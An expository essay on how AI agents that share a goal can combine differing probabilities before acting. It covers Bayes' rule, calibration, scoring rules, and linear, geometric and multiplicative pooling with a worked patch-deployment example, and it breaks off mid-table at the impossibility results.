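# How AI agents with shared goals should combine different probabilities before acting

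## One goal, several probabilities and one decision

Opinion pooling combines several agents' probabilities for the same facts into one set for the group. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give the examples of a climate panel that must submit a single report to a government and a jury that must settle the facts of a case. Opinion pooling is mainly a topic in statistics and philosophy. Team theory, a related field in economics, studies decision makers who share one payoff but each see only part of the relevant information.

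Both subjects arise in groups whose members all want the same thing. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) asks how a group with "different opinions (but the same values)" should decide, using the example of a company board considering an investment in an anvil factory. Success would bring in 10 thousand dollars and failure would cost 11 thousand. Half the board gives success a probability of 2/3, the other half gives it 1/3, and every member cares only about the company's expected money. The investment would gain 3 thousand dollars on average under the first probability and lose 4 thousand under the second. All members have equal say, and the board has no rule for deciding what to do next.

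Teams of AI agents are in much the same position. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots whose sensors pick up different things, and coding agents that inspect different files because the whole repository will not fit into one context window (the amount of text a language model can take in at once). Splitting information up like this can hurt performance. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took legal, financial, medical and software problems and identified a minimal set of facts that settles each one. It then compared one model that had all the facts with a team whose members each had only some of them. Across eight language models, the team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower on average, although its members had the same facts between them. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their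 facts in the source documents.

### The patch

Suppose two agents, A and B, maintain a piece of software and must decide together whether to deploy a patch. A safe patch gains 1. A faulty one costs 4. Waiting gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the patch is safe, deploying has an expected value of

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. Agent A puts p at 0.70, so by its lights deploying is worth −0.5 and the team should wait. Agent B puts p at 0.85, which makes deploying worth +0.25.

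A and B value the outcomes the same way, so they would make the same decision if they agreed on p. Both would deploy if they believed p was 0.9 and wait if they believed it was 0.75. If B had assigned a faulty patch a loss of only 1, its threshold would have been 0.5, and the two would have had to argue about losses as well. With a shared goal, they disagree only about whether the patch is safe. This makes the problem narrower than most group decisions, but it still isn't easy, because the agents can't act on both probabilities.

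### Credences and Bayes' rule

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credences to action through betting. An agent with a credence of 0.8 should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. This is a toy principle, and the entry notes exceptions, such as someone who hates gambling. Deploying the patch is like buying that ticket for $80, because the team stakes 4 and gets back 5 if the patch is safe. A would pay at most $70 for the ticket and B up to $85.

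An agent's prior is the probability it assigns to a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. The agent then updates that probability by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

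Say A starts with a credence of 0.5 that the patch is safe, which is odds of 1. It runs a test that 70% of safe patches and 30% of faulty ones pass, and the patch passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, so A's odds become 2.33 and its credence 0.70. B also starts at 0.5 but runs a more accurate test, which 85% of safe patches and 15% of faulty ones pass. The patch passes again, so B's odds become 5.67 and its credence 0.85.

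An agent that knew both results could multiply the starting odds by both ratios if the tests are independent given the patch's true state (a safe patch that passes one test is no more likely than other safe patches to pass the other). This gives odds of 13.2 and a credence of 0.93. Many writers prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up.

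| | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| A's test alone | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Threshold for deploying | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B's test alone | 0.85 | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| Both tests, if independent | 0.93 | 13.2 | 2.58 |

Agents can agree on an action that their combined evidence doesn't support. If two agents each reached 0.70 by separate, independent tests, both would vote to wait, but combining their evidence raises the probability to 0.84, which favours deploying the patch.

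Some AI forecasting systems already work this way. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that derives a base probability from a quantitative model where it can, then multiplies the odds by one factor for each development the model leaves out. Before multiplying, the agent merges or drops factors that share an underlying cause, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

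It also matters who has seen what, because combining probabilities can count the same evidence twice. Private evidence is known to only one agent, and shared evidence is known to all of them. If A and B had both watched the same two tests, multiplying their odds together would count each result twice.

A credence also doesn't always convey the evidence behind it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. Whatever each agent sees, its credence that the two match is 0.5. The agents would learn nothing by exchanging those credences, but they would know whether the connectors match if they told each other the types.

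### What makes a probability good

An agent is calibrated if its credences match frequencies. In Shi and colleagues' example, actions to which an agent assigns 0.7 should turn out correct about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful but weaker than it sounds, because two calibrated agents can still disagree.

In a variant of the example, 70 of every 100 patches are safe, and A knows nothing else. A gives every patch a 0.70 probability of being safe and is perfectly calibrated. B has a check that sorts the patches into two equal groups, one 85% safe and the other 55% safe. B reports those figures, so it is calibrated too. Acting alone, though, A would deploy nothing, while B would deploy the safer half and gain an average of 0.25 per deployed patch. A lacks what Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call sharpness in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Sharpness is the concentration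 of the forecasts, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they are to 0 or 1.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. If the patch proves safe, a forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 and one of 0.85 scores 0.02. If it proves faulty, they score 0.49 and 0.72. Over all the patches just described, A averages 0.21 and B about 0.19. Brier (1950) devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He summed the squared differences over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice today's. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale.

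Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in April and May 2026, Cao and colleagues report a score of 0.1225 for their system running on GPT-5.4, compared with 0.1494 for the market's own prices.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true credence. (The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse.) An agent whose credence is 0.70 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.70, 0.23 if it reports 0.85, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the same agent would do best to exaggerate, since it would expect 0.42 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming certainty. A proper rule encourages honest reporting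 only if the agent cares about its score, and an agent that cares about what the team does next may have other reasons to shade its report.

### Why A and B differ

So far A and B have differed because they ran different tests. The same two numbers could have other causes, and the team should not treat every case alike.

When the evidence differs, each report reflects only part of it, so the right group credence can lie outside the range of the individual ones. With a common starting point of 0.5 and independent tests, it was 0.93, above both A's 0.70 and B's 0.85. Had both agents started at 0.9, each test would have lowered its agent's credence to the present figure, and the two tests together would lower it to 0.60. No average of 0.70 and 0.85 gives either answer. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) cites the general result that a non-trivial weighted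 average is never the best way to combine calibrated forecasts under a squared-error score. If B had already counted A's test, the group credence would just be B's 0.85.

The agents may instead have seen the same evidence but started from different priors. Suppose both saw only the first test, with its ratio of 2.33. A began at 0.50 and reached 0.70. B reached 0.85, so it must have begun at about 0.71. Swapping evidence can't help because they have both seen the same test. New shared evidence multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so B's odds stay 2.4 times A's however much arrives. But the gap may stop mattering in practice. One more test with a ratio of 10 would take A to 0.96 and B to 0.98, and both would deploy.

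Bayesians have long disagreed about whether either agent in such a case has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require more, usually that an agent spread its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to. If the subjective side is right, the evidence alone doesn't determine one correct group credence, and the team may have to settle for a fair compromise. Dietrich and List distinguish this procedural aim, that the group's probabilities fairly represent its members', from the epistemic aim, that they reflect the evidence. They add that a member can act on a compromise without adopting it, so A might privately keep its 0.70. It still seems wise to ask where a prior came from before treating the difference as unexplained. If B started at 0.71 because 17 of the last 24 patches it saw were safe,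 then B has evidence that A lacks, and the case belongs with the previous one.

Finally, A and B may share both prior and evidence but interpret the evidence differently. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, use the standard example, which comes from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20% tip. One calculates in her head that each owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now give the two answers equal credence, which doesn't mean believing the answer is $44, since neither has any reason to think that correct. Others hold that whoever reasoned properly may keep her original view. Underlying this dispute is the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a proposition. Anyone who accepts it has to say that at least one of the two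 diners has made a mistake.

The obvious remedy for the diners, and for agents with a test log, is to check again. If they can't, and neither agent is known to be the better reader, averaging makes sense because independent errors tend to cancel. The average here is 0.775, just short of the threshold, so the team would wait. If the agents had each seen different evidence and the prior were 0.5, the team would have deployed on the same reports.

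Language models misread evidence too. Chu and Shen gave one a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it answered correctly from the requested entry in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it got all 25 right. It can be hard to tell a misreading from a difference in evidence. Satopää and colleagues use an experiment in which 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. Everyone saw the same pictures, but the researchers' model assumes that the students used different parts of them. It predicted the true weights better than standard methods that attribute the spread in guesses to error.

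### What the team can do

A and B have four options. They can share their evidence, so that each forms a credence from everything the team knows. They can exchange credences and revise them in response to each other until they agree. They can pool their credences, which means combining 0.70 and 0.85 with a fixed formula and acting on the result. Or one can defer to the other, either by adopting its credence or by letting it decide.

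Exchanging evidence seems the best of these options when it is possible, because it deals with private evidence directly and may reveal a misreading. Often it isn't possible. Shi and colleagues list limits on bandwidth, memory and context length, as well as observations in a format the receiving agent cannot interpret. Even an agent that receives all the evidence may process it incorrectly. The other three options need less information, but each depends on an assumption about why the credences differ.

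## Three formulas for pooling probabilities and the axioms behind them

A team can apply a fixed pooling formula, or pooling rule, without exchanging any evidence, which is both the main attraction of pooling and the source of most of its problems. The literature concentrates on the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools, which all use possible worlds, or complete descriptions of how the relevant facts might turn out. An event is a set of worlds. The patch example has two worlds so far, one in which the patch is safe and one in which it is faulty.

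### Calculating the pools

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the agents' probabilities, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, A's and B's probabilities average 0.775, so the team waits. The team would deploy only if B had more than two thirds of the weight.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, averages by multiplying. For each world, the team raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1 across all the worlds. With two equally weighted agents, this means taking square roots:

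safe: √(0.70 × 0.85) = 0.771

faulty: √(0.30 × 0.15) = 0.212

These add up to 0.983, so the pooled credence is 0.771/0.983, or 0.784. With only two worlds, averaging the agents' log-odds gives the same answer. The team waits again, though B would now need only about 61% of the weight to change the decision.

The multiplicative pool uses the full product of the agents' probabilities and corrects it for the prior. For n agents with a common prior, the group's probability for each world is proportional to

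(P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ) / prior^(n−1).

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2010) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. Suppose each agent has seen different evidence, and the pieces of evidence are independent given the facts. A group that had all the evidence would multiply the prior by the likelihood of each piece. Each agent's credence is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of its own evidence, so the group can recover each likelihood by dividing that agent's credence by the prior. With n agents, the group divides by the prior n times, and one of those divisions cancels against the prior it started with. The group can therefore use everything its members learned without any of them describing their evidence, but it has to know the prior.

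For A and B, this means multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds. As before, a common prior of 0.5 gives 0.93 and a common prior of 0.9 gives 0.60. A prior of 0.8 gives 0.77, so the team should wait. It should act only if the prior is below roughly 0.77.

The team can't tell from the two reports which of these cases it is in. Even the direction of the evidence depends on the prior. If the prior was 0.8, A's evidence counted against the patch and B's in its favour. Dietrich concludes that current credences alone can't determine what a group should believe when its members have private evidence. Each agent's prior and current credence together are enough, provided the evidence is independent.

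The agents may also have started from different priors. Dietrich and List suggest forming a group prior by geometric pooling and then updating it on what each agent learned. If A moved from 0.50 to 0.70 and B from 0.80 to 0.85, the group prior is 0.67. A's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33 and B's by 1.42, which raises the group's probability to 0.87.

### Pooling one event at a time

Much of the theory follows what Dietrich and List call the axiomatic method, which means stating the requirements a good rule should meet and then working out which rules meet them. Event-wise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the agents' probabilities for that event. Whole-opinion unanimity requires the group to adopt the agents' probabilities if they agree on the probability of every event. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that with more than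 two worlds, only linear pools satisfy both requirements.

The proof needs three events, X, Y and Z, exactly one of which is true. Event-wise independence gives the group a separate formula for each event, and the three results must sum to 1 whatever the agents believe. Together with unanimity, it also implies that the group gives an event probability 0 if every agent does. Suppose each agent moves all its probability for Y over to X. The group now gives Y probability 0, but its total for X and Y can't change because no agent's probability for Z has changed. The formula for X, applied to each agent's total for X and Y, must therefore equal the old results for X and Y added together. If every agent started with probability 0 for X, this shows that X and Y have the same formula. So a single formula works for every event, and it gives the same total whether the group adds probabilities before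 or after applying it. The only such formulas whose results stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights sum to 1.

With two worlds there is no third event to hold fixed, and the geometric pool also passes both tests. The theorem makes a difference in the patch example only when there is a third world. Suppose the patch could be faulty in two ways, a memory leak or data corruption, and either would mean a loss of 4. A assigns probability 0.28 to a leak and 0.02 to corruption, while B assigns 0.01 and 0.14. Their probabilities that the patch is safe are still 0.70 and 0.85, so the linear pool is still 0.775. But the geometric pool rises from 0.784 to 0.88, so the team deploys. It rises because each fault looks very unlikely to one of the agents, and the geometric average of two very unequal numbers is much lower than their arithmetic average.

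Someone who controls the list of possibilities could use this to manipulate the decision. Splitting "faulty" into two entries changed the decision, although neither agent changed its credence that the patch is safe. Dietrich and List give protection against such manipulation as a practical argument for event-wise independence. They add that event-wise independence lets a panel break up a complicated question and pool one event at a time.

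0.88 isn't obviously wrong, though. If A has good evidence against corruption and B has good evidence against a leak, a fault of either kind is less likely than each of them thinks. The linear pool can't reflect this, because it ignores how each agent divides the probability of a fault between corruption and a leak. Dietrich and List similarly see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately.

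Linear pooling also rules out giving agents more weight on the subjects they know best. Suppose the team trusts A completely about leaks and B completely about corruption, and averages their credences that the patch is safe. It would get 0.28 for a leak, 0.14 for corruption and 0.775 for a safe patch, which sum to 1.195 instead of 1.

### Updating on evidence everyone receives

Suppose A and B both read a bug report that is ten times as likely if the patch is faulty. If they update first, A's probability falls to 0.19 and B's to 0.36, and their linear pool is 0.28. If they pool first, they start from 0.775, and updating on the report lowers the group's probability to 0.26, even though the team has the same information in both cases.

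External Bayesianity requires both orders to give the same result, and geometric pools satisfy it. Updating on the bug report multiplies every agent's probability for a given world by the same likelihood, before rescaling. The pool raises that likelihood to the power of each agent's weight, and since the weights sum to 1, the product contains the likelihood exactly once. In the example, the geometric pool is 0.27 in either order.

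A group that violates the axiom gives power to whoever decides when to release information. Dietrich and List point out that this person might only want to improve the group's opinion. Such a group may also accept a series of bets that guarantees it a loss.

Genest showed in 1984 that geometric pools satisfy both external Bayesianity and whole-opinion unanimity. So do geometric pools whose weights depend on the agents' opinions, so long as shared evidence never changes the weights. Further axioms leave only the standard geometric pools, but Dietrich and List describe these axioms as technical and "arguably not independently compelling". For continuous quantities such as a vehicle's position, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) shows that one extra requirement is enough to leave only the standard pools. The requirement is that, apart from rescaling,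 the pooled density at a point depends only on the agents' densities at that point.

The geometric pool violates event-by-event unanimity, which requires the group to keep any probability that all its members give to an event, even if they disagree about other things. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) describe two agents who both give the first of three worlds a probability of 1/4. One agent gives the second and third worlds 1/4 and 1/2, and the other gives them 1/2 and 1/4. The geometric pool raises the first world's probability to 0.26.

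If one agent gives a world probability 0, geometric pooling gives it probability 0 for the whole group. This matters in tracking systems, where several sensors are used to locate an unknown number of objects. Koliander and colleagues report that geometric pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, and linear pooling to false alarms.

### Private evidence and the multiplicative pool

Now suppose A and B both start at 0.5 and only A runs its test. The team should end up at 0.70 whether A updates before they pool or tells the team the result afterwards. If A updates first, however, the linear and geometric pools both give 0.60. They average A's 0.70 with B's 0.5, which is lower only because B hasn't seen the test result.

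Dietrich and List turn this into an axiom, individualwise Bayesianity. It requires one agent's private evidence to have the same effect whether that agent updates on it before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards. They prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy it.

A multiplicative pool satisfies the axiom because multiplying A's probabilities by a likelihood multiplies the product, and so the group's probabilities, by the same likelihood. To show that no other rule satisfies it, the proof starts with every agent spreading its probability evenly over the worlds. The group's probabilities at that point are called the calibrating function. The proof then treats the first agent's actual probabilities as the likelihoods of evidence that this agent has just received. By the axiom, the group must multiply its own probabilities by the same numbers. Repeating this for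 each agent leaves the group with the calibrating function times the product of everyone's probabilities, which is a multiplicative pool.

The axiom allows any calibrating function, but it is common sense that the group should keep the common prior if nobody has private evidence. The calibrating function must then be proportional to 1/prior^(n−1), the same correction that Dietrich derived from Bayes' rule.

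Multiplicative pooling gives badly wrong results when the agents share evidence. With a prior of 0.5, the bug report should lower the team's probability from 0.93 to 0.57. If both agents read the report before pooling, the formula counts it twice and gives 0.12.

### Matching the rule to the evidence

Dietrich and List conclude that the right rule depends on what information the agents have. If they all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, geometric pooling is reasonable. If their information is private, apart from a fixed background that everyone knows, they should use multiplicative pooling. Neither formula fits evidence that partly overlaps. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified only on procedural grounds, as a fair way to represent the agents' opinions.

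The difference is clearest when the agents agree. Suppose A and B both say 0.9. If they have read the same test log and interpreted it the same way, the group credence should also be 0.9. If they started at 0.5 and ran independent tests, each has evidence that the other lacks, and the group credence should be 0.99. If they started at 0.96 and ran independent tests, each has found a separate reason for doubt. The group credence should then be 0.77, so the team should wait even though either agent alone would deploy.

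The table compares the pools, excluding the case where one agent gets all the weight. It assumes more than two worlds, except in the last row.

| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-wise independence | Yes | No | No |
| Whole-opinion unanimity | Yes | Yes | Only if the agents still hold the prior |
| Event-by-event unanimity | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity (shared evidence) | No | Yes | No |
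| Individualwise Bayesianity (private evidence) | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps events independent whenever all agents think they are | No | No | No |
| Group credence for the patch | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.93, 0.77 or 0.60 with a prior of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 |

Failing to preserve independence may not be a serious fault. Dietrich and List argue that a group needs to preserve independence only where it reflects causal structure, not where it results from numerical coincidence. More generally, Elkin and Pettigrew warn that a pooling rule can very rarely satisfy every attractive axiom.

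It can also be hard to tell whether evidence is shared. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) imagine two expert chicken-sexers looking at the same chick, one 70% sure that it is male and the other 90% sure. Neither can explain why, and they may be responding to different visual cues. If this counts as shared evidence, geometric pooling gives 0.82. If the cues are separate and independent, and the prior is 0.5, the answer is 0.95. The same problem could arise when two language models read the same file.

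### Upco

Easwaran and colleagues study how one agent should revise its credence after learning another's. They propose a rule called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For credences p and q in a claim, the new credence is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This is the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior, which for a yes-or-no question means 0.5. It gives 0.93 for the patch. In effect, A treats B's odds of 5.67 as the likelihood ratio of a new piece of evidence. A report of 0.5 changes nothing, and two reports above 0.5 produce a pooled probability higher than either, which the authors call synergy. They fault linear averaging because it can never produce synergy.

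Upco is a heuristic. Easwaran and colleagues hold that an agent should ideally update on the other agent's report by Bayes' rule, as on any evidence. But that requires a view on how likely each possible report would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and few agents have one. Upco is much easier to use, but its uniform prior can cause large errors. If A and B know only that nine patches in ten are safe, both will report 0.9 and upco will give about 0.99, although neither has any evidence about this patch.

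The assumption is more natural for some questions than for others. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who want to know how often a coin lands heads. Each starts with a uniform prior over the possible rates and privately tosses the coin 20 times. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Linear pooling gives a distribution with two peaks, as if the coin must be biased one way or the other. Upco gives the same distribution they would have after seeing all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads. If one person had started from a different prior and the other knew it, dividing by that prior would correct the result. If the prior is unknown, upco has the same effect as combining the two people's priors and then updating on all the tosses. That may be desirable if the other person's prior reflects expertise.

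Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend upco in a different way. Suppose you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, and you read a column by an equally well-informed writer who says 80%. Upco raises your confidence to 73%. You then adjust your other opinions by Jeffrey conditionalization, which doesn't change your credences conditional on the candidate's winning or losing. Next you read a second column, which gives a candidate for another seat a 60% chance. It seems the order in which you read the columns shouldn't matter.

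Before reading either column, you have these probabilities for the two races:

- both candidates win: 0.3
- only the first wins: 0.1
- only the second wins: 0.2
- neither wins: 0.4

With upco, each column multiplies some of these numbers by constants, so the second candidate's chance ends up at 72% whichever column you read first. If you average instead, it ends up at 59% when you read about the first candidate first and 63% when you read about the second first.

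Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order in which you consult people irrelevant, given four other conditions. The rule must be continuous and treat the two opinions symmetrically. When the other opinion is 0.5, raising yours must raise the result. Two opinions of 0.5 must combine to give 0.5. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that these requirements won't always be appropriate. Symmetry is wrong if one party knows more, for example, and order should matter if a pundit will give a worse answer after learning that you asked a rival first.

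For a team with a known prior, the last condition is the one to question, because it alone excludes multiplicative pools with other priors, which also give the same result in either order. The theorem is therefore a good argument for multiplying, but it gives no independent reason to think the prior is 0.5.

### A defence of geometric pooling

Baccelli and Stewart argue that geometric pooling can handle private evidence. They assume the agents share a prior that gives every world some probability, and that each agent learns something true that rules out some worlds. They also assume that everyone knows what each agent might have learned, and that the agents report their probabilities for every world. Under these conditions, geometric pooling gives exactly the probabilities that a Bayesian with all the agents' evidence would have.

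Their example has four equally likely worlds. One agent learns that the fourth is false and gives the others 1/3 each. Another learns that the truth is either the first or the fourth and gives each of those 1/2. Only the first world is consistent with both reports. The geometric pool makes it certain, so the veto is an advantage here. The linear pool gives it 0.42 and spreads the rest over worlds that one of the agents knows to be false. The geometric pool's weights don't affect the result, as long as none of them is zero, because the worlds that neither agent rules out keep their original proportions.

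This is consistent with the patch example, where geometric pooling gave 0.784 although the right answer with a prior of 0.5 was 0.93, because the agents there reported probabilities only for whether the patch was safe. Suppose each world also specifies whether A's test and B's test pass, which makes eight worlds. Each agent rules out the worlds in which its own test fails. Only the two worlds in which both tests pass remain, with prior probabilities of 0.2975 if the patch is safe and 0.0225 if it is faulty. The ratio is 13.2 to 1, so the geometric pool over the eight worlds gives a probability of 0.93 that the patch is safe.

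Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, raise three objections. Other rules, including one based on the harmonic mean, do equally well under the same conditions. If the agents' priors differ, the geometric pool blends those too, although an agent may want only the other's evidence. And an agent that reports its probabilities for all the worlds has already revealed what it learned, so it would be easier to share the evidence directly. For AI teams, the last objection seems the most important. B learns nothing useful from A's eight probabilities that it wouldn't learn from "my test passed". Baccelli and Stewart accept a trade-off between how little information a rule needs and how closely it matches Bayesian updating.

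With less detailed reports, geometric pooling tends to understate the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider one person who sees 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another who sees 30 heads in a different 100 tosses. If they pool their probabilities for the coin's possible rates of heads geometrically, they get the same result as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool centers on the right rate but gives the evidence half the weight it should.

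### When averaging gives the right answer

Dietrich and List's verdict that linear pooling has only a procedural justification is a little too harsh, because averaging is sometimes the right way to combine the evidence. Koliander and colleagues note that the linear pool has the same form as an average over rival models. Suppose A's 0.70 assumes that the patch will run on an old server and B's 0.85 assumes a new one. If each server is equally likely, the probability that the patch is safe is 0.775 by the ordinary rules of probability. The weights are then the probabilities of the two assumptions rather than a measure of respect for each agent. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* also recommends averaging for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but it prefers the geometric mean of the odds for forecasts that already take everything into account.

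Averaging can also work when the agents have estimated a frequency from separate samples. Suppose A has watched 100 similar patches, of which 70 were safe, and B has watched another 100, of which 85 were safe. Together they have seen 155 safe patches out of 200, or 77.5%, which is the average of their two estimates. The multiplicative pool of 0.93 would be far too high, even though their evidence is entirely private. The multiplicative formula requires the two samples to be independent once we know whether the new patch is safe. They aren't, because both depend on the underlying rate of safe patches, so a good result in one sample makes a good result in the other more likely. Multiplication works if the agents report a probability for each possible rate instead of a single probability for the next patch.

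Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the simple average comes close to the Bayesian answer when the samples are large and equal in size. With unequal samples, each agent's weight should be proportional to its number of observations. If B had watched 900 patches and A only 100, with the same success rates as before, the combined frequency would be 83.5%, and the team should deploy.

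## Sure losses and impossibility results for group probabilities

Averaging has another drawback, which appears only when a group makes several connected decisions. If the members average their credences again for each decision, they can accept a pair of bets that loses money whatever happens. Russell and colleagues show this with the board of Acme, the company that was considering an anvil factory.

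### Acme's two bets

Acme could also invest in a balloon factory, which would succeed or fail a year after the anvil factory. The half of the board that gives anvils a 2/3 chance of success gives balloons a 1/3 chance, and the other half reverses these numbers. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent.

A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. The anvil optimists give "only anvils succeed" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and "only balloons succeed" 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, for a total of 5/9. The balloon optimists swap the two numbers and also get 5/9. The average is therefore 5/9, and the board accepts, expecting to gain about $560.

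A year later anvils have failed, so the first bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker now offers a second bet, which costs 18 thousand and returns 37 thousand if balloons fail. Half the board thinks the probability that balloons fail is 2/3, and the other half thinks it is 1/3. The average is 1/2, so the expected gain is 0.5 thousand and the board accepts again. It has now paid 38 thousand for two bets that together will return 37 thousand whether balloons succeed or fail.

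| Net result, in thousands of dollars | Balloons succeed | Balloons fail |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +17 | −20 |
| Second bet | −18 | +19 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

If anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the same terms on balloons succeeding, and the board would still have lost 1 thousand for certain. The board's rule would commit it to both bets even if she had announced her plan in advance.

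No member acting alone would face a certain loss. An anvil optimist would take the first bet, and if anvils failed she would take the second to limit her loss. But if anvils succeeded she would refuse the second bet and keep the first, which she would then give a 2/3 chance of paying.

The board loses because the order of averaging and conditionalizing (updating by Bayes' rule after learning that an event is true) matters, as it did with the bug report. If the board averages before it learns about anvils, it gives 5/18 to "only balloons succeed" and 4/18 to "neither succeeds". Only those two worlds remain once anvils fail, so balloons have a 5/9 chance of success and the second bet is bad. If the board instead averages the updated credences, it gets 1/2 for balloons and the bet looks good.

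Each answer is reasonable on one view of the disagreement. If one half of the board has the right probabilities and nobody knows which, then 5/9 is correct, because the failure of anvils is evidence for the balloon optimists, who thought it twice as likely as the others did. If both halves are somewhat wrong and each factory has an even chance of succeeding, then 1/2 is correct. But in that case the first bet also had only a 1/2 chance of paying, and the board should have refused it. The board's mistake is to act on the first view for one bet and the second view for the other.

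### Agreement for opposite reasons

The geometric pool avoids the sure loss. Both halves of the board give 2/9 to "both succeed" and 2/9 to "neither succeeds". They give 4/9 and 1/9, in opposite orders, to the other two worlds, and the geometric mean is also 2/9. After rescaling, each world has a probability of 1/4. The first bet then has a 1/2 chance of paying and an expected loss of 1.5 thousand, so the board refuses it. The board would still accept the second bet, but that bet on its own can win or lose.

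The drawback is that the board has refused a bet that every member thinks is good. Pooling only the credences in "exactly one succeeds" and its opposite would preserve the 5/9, but Russell and colleagues note that this discards information the board needs for the later bets.

Economists use the term spurious unanimity for agreement that rests on conflicting reasons. It usually involves people who differ in both beliefs and tastes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes how these differences can cancel out and leave a superficial consensus. The paper finds the same problem among people with conflicting tastes who share a set of probabilities, because each can rely on a different member of the set. Acme's members have the same values but disagree about two facts, and those disagreements cancel in much the same way. The anvil optimists like the first bet mainly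 because they expect only anvils to succeed, an outcome the others give a 1/9 chance.

It isn't obvious that the board should ignore this agreement. If either half has the right probabilities, the bet has a 5/9 chance of paying off, so the agreement is misleading only if both halves are wrong.

Elkin and Pettigrew also give a general argument for respecting unanimous rankings. They imagine three altruists who value outcomes identically and want to rank charities. It would be odd for the group to rank charity B above charity A if every member expected A to do more good. Linear pooling prevents this, because the group's expected value for each charity is a weighted average of the members' expected values. Elkin and Pettigrew use a theorem by Philippe Mongin to show that no other way of pooling credences into a single set of probabilities always prevents it.

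*On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew 2016) makes a similar argument about accuracy. If a group's credences are not a weighted average of its members' credences, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. This holds for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule that adds up the scores for individual claims. For example, every member of Acme's board expects a credence of 5/9 that exactly one factory will succeed to score better than a credence of 1/2.

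But Pettigrew defends a summary of the members' opinions, not what the group could know by combining its information. In his example, two historians each find one of two documents that together prove a theory. Each thinks the other document is unlikely to turn up, so both give the theory a low probability, and a summary of their opinions should do the same. A team choosing an action cares about the proof, so when its members have private evidence, it has good reason to depart from a probability they agree on.

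### Three impossibility results

A cleverer formula might seem able to respect agreement and still avoid sure losses. Russell and colleagues prove that this is often impossible. They assume that the group's credences depend only on the members' current credences, that the group has at least two members, and that there are at least three worlds, but finitely many. Besides event-wise independence and event-by-event unanimity, they use four requirements:

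- **Conditionalization:** if all members learn that the same event is true, the group gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating. This is weaker than external Bayesianity, which also covers evidence that makes worlds more or less likely without ruling any out.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single member's credences are always the group's credences.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which credences.
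- **Neutrality:** the formula treats all worlds alike, so rearranging the members' credences over the worlds rearranges the group's credences in the same way.

| | No rule satisfies all of these | Size of group |
|---|---|---|
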